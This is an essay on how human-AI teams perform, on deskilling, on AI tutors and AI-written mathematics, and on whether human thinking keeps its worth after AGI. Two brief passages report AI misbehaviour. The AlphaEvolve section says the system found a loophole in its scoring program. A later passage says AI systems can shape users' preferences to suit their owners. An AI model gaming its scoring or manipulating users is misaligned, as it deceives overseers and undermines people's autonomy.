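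For some years, teams of people and chess programs did better than programs alone. At a 2014 tournament, the teams won 53 games and programs playing alone won 42, according to an article by Kevin Kelly in Wired. Programs have since become so strong that a person who overrules one usually chooses a worse move. In correspondence chess, where players may use computers and take days over each move, most games between top players now end in draws.

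Teams of humans and computers were the best chess players for perhaps 15 or 20 years after Deep Blue. The later history of chess suggests that such a period can end, though people often cite those years as evidence that humans and AI will always do best together. The period may last much longer in fields where the goal is less clear than checkmate.

### When does a team beat its better half?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI did better alone.

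| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling bird species apart | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

To gain from working with a machine, people have to know when to trust it. People who were good at recognising birds could also tell when the machine was wrong. People who were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews could not tell which of the machine's answers to reject, so they rejected good ones along with bad.

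Teams did better when they had to create something, such as a text or an image, than when they had to choose between options. However, few of the experiments involved creative work, and nearly all predate today's language models. The pattern in the table should still hold for better machines, because it depends on how the human and the machine compare in ability. If it does, adding a human reviewer will help less as AI improves, unless the reviewer has information that the machine lacks.

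### Do people lose the skills they hand over?

A human reviewer also has to stay good at the job. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find bowel growths that can turn into cancer. They looked only at examinations that doctors did without the AI. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

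A drop of six points could lead to deaths, but the study can't show that AI caused it, because the researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random. The clinics were also doing far more examinations in total by the second period, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they are unlikely to have forgotten how within three months. They may instead have got used to waiting for the machine to point things out, which would be a problem of attention and perhaps easier to reverse.

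Experiments provide firmer evidence about people who are still learning. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils. Some were given a chatbot while they practised mathematics. Their practice scores rose by 48%, but in an exam without the chatbot they scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had it. Another group got a version that gave hints designed by teachers and held back the answers. Their practice scores rose by 127%, and they did about as well in the exam as pupils without AI.

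AI assistance can also reduce how much adults learn. Shen and Tamkin (2026), two researchers who worked with Anthropic, asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a code library they didn't know. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things learned more than those who had it write the code.

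None of these studies lasted long enough to show what happens over a career. Many people worry that firms that hire no juniors now will have no experts in 15 years. That is a reasonable inference from the hiring figures, but it depends on firms still needing human experts then and having no other way to train them.

### Three trials of AI tutors

AI can also teach, and three randomised trials in 2026 tested how well. Their results are in standard deviations, a measure of how much pupils' scores vary.

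| Trial | Who took part | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (June 2026) | Pupils in Sierra Leone, eight weeks, led by teachers | Mathematics scores up by 0.26 |
| Oreopoulos and Low (August 2026), *One Click Away* | 18 middle schools in Tennessee | Small gains, similar to those without the AI tutor |
| Liu and colleagues (October 2026) | Classes of 30 instructors at a US university | Final grades down by 0.37 |

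An increase of 0.26 would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, and a decrease of 0.37 would move one to about the 36th. Google DeepMind equates its result with more than a year of typical progress in Sierra Leone, but this partly reflects how little students there usually learn in a year. Google was also testing its own product.

Students were assigned at random, so differences in ability between the three groups and the students they were compared with probably don't explain the results. How they used the tutor probably mattered more. In Sierra Leone a teacher led the sessions, while in Tennessee pupils could use the tutor but seldom did. The university result resembles that of the Turkish pupils who used an ordinary chatbot, though it's unclear whether the cause was the same. Stronger students gained the most in Sierra Leone, so even a tutor that works may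 widen the gap between stronger and weaker pupils.

### Mathematicians

Mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists are now going through what Go players went through, except that AI also writes the papers. As late as 2025, people did much of the work around an AI discovery. For *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues chose 67 problems for Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system, wrote a program to score each attempt, and tightened the scoring when the system found a loophole. They then worked out why the successful attempts worked.

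By late 2026, AI had helped settle some of the most famous open problems, and researchers needed to do much less of this work. A model can produce a complete formal proof for a computer to check. The researcher can still choose the question, check that the formal statement expresses it correctly, and try to understand the answer. Only trying to understand the answer takes long, and researchers can publish without doing it.

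The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has already made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. Under the conference's experimental rules, nobody may submit more than five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

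In November, the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions, up from about 800 for each of the previous two editions. Nobody has measured how many of the authors don't understand their papers. Some of the increase may be good results that the authors understand but could not have found without AI.

A video is a rather weak test of understanding, because AI can write the script and the author can rehearse it. Live questions are harder to prepare for. In *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes a proposal along these lines from a group of theory professors. They want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. Committees rarely needed such a test before, because someone who had found a difficult proof almost always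 understood it.

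## Does human thinking keep its worth if machines do it better?

Suppose a model proves a theorem about prime numbers and a computer checks the proof line by line. Ana, a mathematician, knows the proof exists but chooses not to read it, and after two years of work she proves the theorem herself. Hardly anyone would pay for her proof, because a correct one is already free to download. Whether her two years were worth anything depends on what "worth" means.

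### Four kinds of value

The market price of Ana's proof is what someone would pay for it. Its usefulness is how much better off it makes other people. Its final value is whatever worth it has for its own sake. Standing, which belongs to Ana rather than to her proof, is the respect that other people owe her as a person.

| Kind of value | Question | Answer in Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | What would anyone pay for her proof? | Almost nothing |
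| Usefulness to others | Who is better off because of it? | Few people, unless it is clearer than the machine's or she teaches it |
| Final value | Was it worth doing for its own sake? | Disputed |
| Standing | Does anyone now owe her less respect? | No, according to most moral theories |

Price and usefulness often differ. Water is cheap, although nobody can live without it, because its price reflects what one more litre is worth to people who already have plenty. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, expects the same to happen to thinking. The price of a medical insight could fall close to zero while the insight still helped many people. Thinking would be as useful as ever, but an extra hour of Ana's thinking would add very little.

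### The technocratic inference

The argument from AGI to the worthlessness of human thinking has four premises:

1. Machines will do every kind of thinking at least as well as people, and more cheaply.
2. Nobody will then pay people much to think.
3. If nobody pays much for a person's thinking, it does little for anyone else.
4. If a person's thinking does little for anyone else, it is worth little.

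It follows that human thinking will be worth little. Some people go further and conclude that they themselves will be worth less.

Premises 1 and 2 are predictions, and both may be wrong. *What will remain for people to do*, an essay published by Columbia University's Knight Institute, argues that some paid work would remain even if machines were more productive at everything, because of comparative advantage, because some customers prefer a person, and because people think some decisions require human moral judgment. But the argument is worth testing on the assumption that both predictions come true.

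The argument moves from price to worth in premises 3 and 4. Premise 3 goes from price to usefulness, and it is often false. A father who helps his daughter with her homework earns nothing for it, but she may still learn a lot. Premise 4 goes from usefulness to worth. People who fully accept the technocratic view already believe this premise, but everyone else needs a reason to believe it.

Ruan says that treating lost wages as evidence of lost human worth is a "category error", a confusion of two different kinds of thing. Friendship, contemplation and art can be valuable even if nobody pays for them and machines can imitate the results. This seems right about the worth of people, but calling the inference a category error doesn't prove that it is one. A committed technocrat would reply that human worth and economic worth belong to the same category. Lost wages can also be good evidence of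 lost *usefulness*. If translators' pay collapses because free machine translations are excellent, other people need translators less.

The answer depends heavily on the theory of value one adopts. Song (2026), in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, assumes that only living workers create new value, however good the machines are.

### Price and dignity

In 1785, Immanuel Kant wrote that everything has either a price or a dignity. If something has a price, an equivalent can replace it, as one taxi can replace another, whereas something with dignity has no equivalent. Kant thought that people have dignity because they are capable of morality, however clever they are. On this view, a brilliant mathematician has no more dignity than a shop assistant, and neither loses any if a machine outperforms them both.

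Kant's distinction supports the claim that Ana herself has worth, but it gives much less support to the worth of her proof. He wrote that skill and diligence in work have a market price, and that even wit and imagination have a price that depends on people's tastes. Ana's mathematical skill seems to belong with these, so a machine could supply an equivalent. Kant did think that people have a duty to develop their talents, which gives Ana some reason to keep doing mathematics. But an argument that her thinking is still worth doing, and not only that she still matters, has to show that the thinking itself has final value.

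### Effort and achievement

In *Featured Philosop-her*, the philosopher Gwen Bradford (2016) defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that results in a product. The product doesn't have to be valuable. Running a marathon is an achievement even though crossing the finish line has no value in itself. Tying shoelaces is not an achievement for most people, but it is for a man with one arm. Reaching the top of Everest is an achievement if you climb there but not if you take a helicopter.

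This definition doesn't require Ana to be the best or the first, so her proof qualifies. Copying out the machine's proof would have been like taking the helicopter. The machine did make her task slightly easier, because she knew from the start that the theorem was true and never had to look for a counterexample.

According to Bradford, difficulty can make something valuable because it is good for people to exercise the capacities most characteristic of human beings. These include reason and, she argues, the will, which people exercise most when something is hard. A machine can produce Ana's theorem, but it can't exercise her will or reason for her.

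This seems to imply that people should wash their clothes by hand. Bradford accepts that doing so would be an achievement, but says people usually have more valuable achievements to pursue. She also points out that many people bake bread or brew beer when they could easily buy better, which suggests they already value difficult activities for their own sake.

A gifted student who proves Ana's theorem in an afternoon is a harder case for Bradford. Most people would admire this more than two years of struggle, so they seem to value excellence as well as effort, and machines can surpass people in excellence. Someone might also measure difficulty by the effort competitors would need, which would make Ana's theorem easy if machines were among her competitors. But it seems fair to compare Ana only with people, since people don't think less of a sprinter because a car is faster.

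Bradford also says that an achievement is worth more if its product is valuable. Ana's proof would have given the world new knowledge if she had found it before the machine did. Bradford's account therefore supports the claim that her proof keeps some of its value, but it also implies that some is lost.

### Games

In his 1978 book *The Grasshopper*, Bernard Suits defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer who carried the ball to the hole would not be playing golf. Ana's decision not to read the machine's proof works like a rule of golf. It makes her task harder, but it also makes the task possible, because she can't discover a proof she has already read.

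Chess is as popular as ever although programs always win, so a superior machine doesn't have to spoil a game. This is weaker evidence about mathematics, because nobody outside chess ever needed a checkmate, whereas people did need mathematicians to find out which theorems were true. If a machine could prove theorems better than people, a mathematician could spend her days just as before, but her work would be closer to a game because nobody would need her to overcome the obstacles in her way.

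Suits saw this problem decades before language models. He imagined a utopia in which machines supply everything people need and every scientific question has already been answered, and he argued that games would be the only thing left to do. One of his characters continues to do research there for its own sake. His book ends with a darker vision, in which the people decide that lives spent on games are hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that houses built by people are better than houses built by computers, and that problems solved long ago need solving again. So even Suits was unsure whether people could be content with games if they knew they were only playing.

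### Understanding

The machine lets anyone know that the theorem is true, but Ana also knows why. She can say which assumption matters most to the proof, what would go wrong without it and how to adapt the argument to a related problem. A machine may understand all this better than she does, but it can't understand it for her, just as it can't enjoy her dinner for her. Most paid thinking is different, because the client only wants a good result.

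However, this is a better argument for studying the machine's proof than for ignoring it. Wanting to understand gives people a reason to keep learning, but only sometimes a reason to rediscover what machines have already found. A good AI tutor might explain the proof to Ana in two weeks. She might understand it less deeply than if she had found it herself, as the experiments with Turkish pupils and programmers suggest, but she would have the rest of the two years to learn other things.

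Understanding must also have final value for this to count against premise 4. A technocrat could say that understanding is worthless if nobody uses it. Many people would disagree, and would be glad to learn how the universe began even if they could never use the answer.

### Choosing ends

A machine can outperform a person only by some standard. Runners compete on time, and a proof is either correct or not. Suppose Ana has to decide whether to spend the next two years working on another theorem or being with her elderly father. A machine might predict the results of each choice far better than she can, including how she would feel afterwards. But it can't rank the two choices until somebody has decided how much mathematics matters compared with time with her father. If that is for Ana to decide, there is no standard by which the machine could decide it better than she does.

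This argument has limits, because many philosophers think that some ends really are better than others, and a machine might be better than Ana at identifying them. It might also be better at predicting what she would want if she thought about it for longer. She would be foolish to ignore such advice, but she keeps the authority to decide, even if she isn't especially good at deciding. Similarly, a friend may be much better than you at predicting whether your marriage will work, but that doesn't give the friend the right to choose your husband.

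Ana can also lose that authority without noticing. Ruan warns that AI systems can shape the preferences they are supposed to serve, for example by learning which emotions keep a user engaged. If a system spent a year making Ana want whatever suited its owner, the goals she chose would hardly be her own.

### The achievement gap

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm think the loss is more serious than these arguments suggest. According to Scripter's *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (2024), they argue that automation creates "achievement gaps" by reducing people's chances of achieving something meaningful at work. In their view, the value of an achievement depends on what it produces, how much the person contributed, how much effort or sacrifice it took, and whether she did it freely.

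Ana can no longer do well on all of these at once. If she asks a model to prove a new theorem, the result may be important, but she has contributed little. If she proves an old theorem herself, the work is all hers, but it adds little to what people know. Before machines could do mathematics, the same two years could have produced a result that was both important and hers. This is a loss even if Bradford is right that the second proof is an achievement.

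Other workers may lose more than Ana. Danaher and Nyholm distinguish between people who direct machines, people who maintain them and people who follow instructions generated by machines. A warehouse worker who walks a route planned by software may work extremely hard, but extra effort doesn't make up for losing the part of the job that required judgment to the software.

Danaher and Nyholm suggest several remedies, none of which they consider complete. Furniture makers, for example, could add their own carvings to machine-built tables, and workers could take more pride in what their team achieves. People could also look for achievement outside work, in sport, art or family projects. Ana's private proof is an example of this last remedy, but machines can also do many hobbies better than people, so the gap may exist outside work too.

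Scripter argues that the thesis is ambiguous between a weak version and a strong one. The weak version, that automation may cause achievement gaps, is hard to deny. But it does not follow that people will achieve less over their whole lives, as the strong version holds. That depends on what they do with the time they gain, and there is very little evidence about that yet.

### Being needed

Some people would gladly give up achievement if others still needed them. The philosopher Michael Sandel argued in *The Tyranny of Merit* (2020) that people want to contribute to the common good and be recognised for it, and that income alone can't replace this. On this view, Ana's problem is that nobody would be worse off if she stopped, rather than that a machine is better than she is.

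Material progress doesn't solve this problem. *Curing cancer won't redeem AI* (Teslo, 2026) argues that people's fears about AI are largely about losing agency and purpose, so even a cure for cancer wouldn't remove them. A cure would still be worth having, but living longer wouldn't make someone who fears becoming unnecessary any more needed.

The usual reply is that people will still need each other. Collier's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* describes an "emerging consensus" that relationships will remain once machines can do everything else, perhaps along with paid jobs that supply a human touch. Collier is less comfortable with this prospect and gives "two cheers" for the American work ethic. One reason for discomfort is that useful skills allow people to be needed without being liked, as a rude plumber is when a pipe bursts. A companion has to be liked, so an economy based on human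 contact could be hard on shy or awkward people.

Unpaid relationships are a better answer. Ana's father wants a visit from her in particular, and a machine that was better at conversation would not be a substitute. But machines can take over parts of a relationship. Many people already say they find it easier to discuss their problems with an AI than with a therapist, because the AI is more patient. If Ana's father took all his worries to a chatbot, he might still love her but need her less.

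### "Deep Utopia"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the most extreme case of these worries in *Deep Utopia*. He imagines that superintelligence arrives safely and people use it well, which leads to a "post-instrumental" condition in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose.

Hammerton (2024), in a review of Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom separates two problems. In "shallow redundancy", machines do all the jobs. Bostrom considers this relatively superficial and thinks a culture of leisure could solve it, if people learned to enjoy things like art, nature, sport and conversation. In "deep redundancy", people don't need to make an effort even for their own benefit. Tiny robots could keep their bodies fit while they slept, and an AI could edit new knowledge directly into their brains.

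Deep redundancy would undermine one of the best reasons for Ana's project. If an AI could put a complete understanding of the theorem into her head overnight, she wouldn't need to study it or spend two years proving it. The AI could still give her what Bostrom calls "artificial purpose" by designing a challenge for her. For example, it might hide every copy of the proof and give her a reason to look for one. But she would know that the AI had invented the reason only to keep her busy.

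Bostrom is still optimistic. He argues that such lives could contain so much pleasure and beauty that they would make up for any lack of meaning. He also questions whether they would lack meaning. According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life has to be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value. People in deep utopia would fail this test, because machines would produce everything. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate what is good, which they would have more opportunity to do than people have now.

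Hammerton thinks that Bostrom explores these questions well but doesn't explain how to weigh pleasure against meaning or systematically defend his theory of meaning against its rivals. These omissions matter because someone who thinks that meaning requires making a difference will not accept any amount of beauty as a replacement.

Some things may also still depend on people. If Ana had promised her old teacher that she would prove the theorem herself, no machine could keep that promise for her. Apologies and birthday visits are similar, because it matters who makes them. Such purposes are not artificial, and they already make up a large part of family life, but they would probably not satisfy someone who had hoped to change the world.

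### What the company leaders say

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei writes that it is very likely a mistake to think a task is meaningless because an AI could do it better. Most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and it doesn't seem to bother them much. He enjoys trying to get faster at cycling up a mountain and doesn't care that other people are much faster. He thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships, not economic labour.

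This is a good answer to the worry about being outperformed, but a weaker one to the worry about being unnecessary. A village needs its doctor even if she isn't the best in the world, because the best doctor works somewhere else. AGI would, in effect, make the best doctor available in the village too. Amodei partly acknowledges this when he says that people today can still contribute through comparative advantage and may find meaning in the economic value they produce.

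Amodei considers the economic problem harder than the problem of meaning. In the long run, he expects AI to become so capable and cheap that the current economic system no longer makes sense. So he largely accepts the technocratic predictions about the price of human thinking but rejects the conclusion about its worth. His *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) says that society has to "break the link" between producing economic value and self-worth, and that it might handle this badly. He also worried there about people who let an AI tell them what to do and say at every moment. Their lives might go well but would lack freedom and any pride in accomplishment.

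Sam Altman (2025) is more confident in *The Gentle Singularity* that there will be jobs. He writes that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many people today have "fake jobs" and are just playing games to entertain themselves. He hopes the jobs of the distant future will look even more fake to us, and has no doubt that they will feel important to the people doing them. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thinks people have a lasting advantage over AI because they care about other people and not very much about machines.

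Altman has said similar things since. eWeek's *Sam Altman* reports that he believes people will still have "tons of meaning" in their lives, even if their work no longer looks like work to us. In July 2026 he predicted that people would be much busier after superintelligence than they expected, and would complain about it but "secretly" be happy, according to Tangermann (2026) on the news site Futurism.

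Altman therefore mainly disputes the prediction that there will be little demand for human work, and says less about what people's thinking would be worth if that prediction came true. He also forecasts how jobs will feel, which is different from whether they matter. Ana might have been happier if she had never heard about the machine's proof, because she would have believed that she was the first. But most people would not want to be mistaken in that way. Suits's utopians, who convinced themselves that solved problems needed solving, would also have been very satisfied with their jobs by Altman's standard.

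Both men run companies that are trying to build these machines, so they have an interest in reassuring people. But neither accepts that thinking is worth only what it earns.

### Who pays the rent?

Ana could spend two years on her proof only because she had something to live on. If her university had dismissed her when the machine arrived, hearing that difficult activities are good in themselves would have been little comfort. In his examples of swimming and video games, Amodei also assumes that people's basic needs are met. Suits and Bostrom assume that everyone has plenty, which is reasonable in a thought experiment but not in a forecast.

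Amodei says that income is a separate problem. Altman expects the world to become rich enough to consider new policies, though rich countries don't automatically share their wealth. Ruan argues that people's claims on what AI produces should not depend entirely on having a job. Work also provides routine, esteem, companionship and a chance to develop skills, so Ruan wants anyone who replaces workers with machines to account for these losses as well as lost wages.

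Kant's idea of dignity doesn't provide Ana with an income either. It concerns how other people ought to treat her, but they may not treat her that way. If workers lose their bargaining power along with their wages, she could keep her full moral standing and everyone in power could still ignore it.

### Facts and values

Some of these disagreements are about facts, and time will settle them. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. The economist Tyler Cowen goes further and expects people in the foreseeable future to have more meaning than they can easily handle, because they will be living through dramatic changes. Neither prediction has much bearing on a later world in which machines do everything.

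Whether people can be happy without being needed is also partly a question of fact. Unemployment usually lowers people's satisfaction with their lives by more than the loss of income would explain. But Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb found in 2014 that long-term unemployed people in Germany became considerably more satisfied when they reached retirement, although they were no more useful to employers than before. Part of the harm of unemployment therefore seems to come from failing to do what society expects of people of working age. That part might disappear if nobody expected anyone to work. Still, the finding gives limited grounds for optimism about a world without work, because most retired people can look back on years when others needed them.

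Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts, so no experiment could settle them. If Ana were happy, had a secure income and understood her theorem perfectly, Bradford would say that her two years had final value because of how she used her will and reason. Danaher and Nyholm could agree and still say that she had lost the chance of a greater achievement. A strict technocrat would say that she had spent two years producing a copy of a free document.
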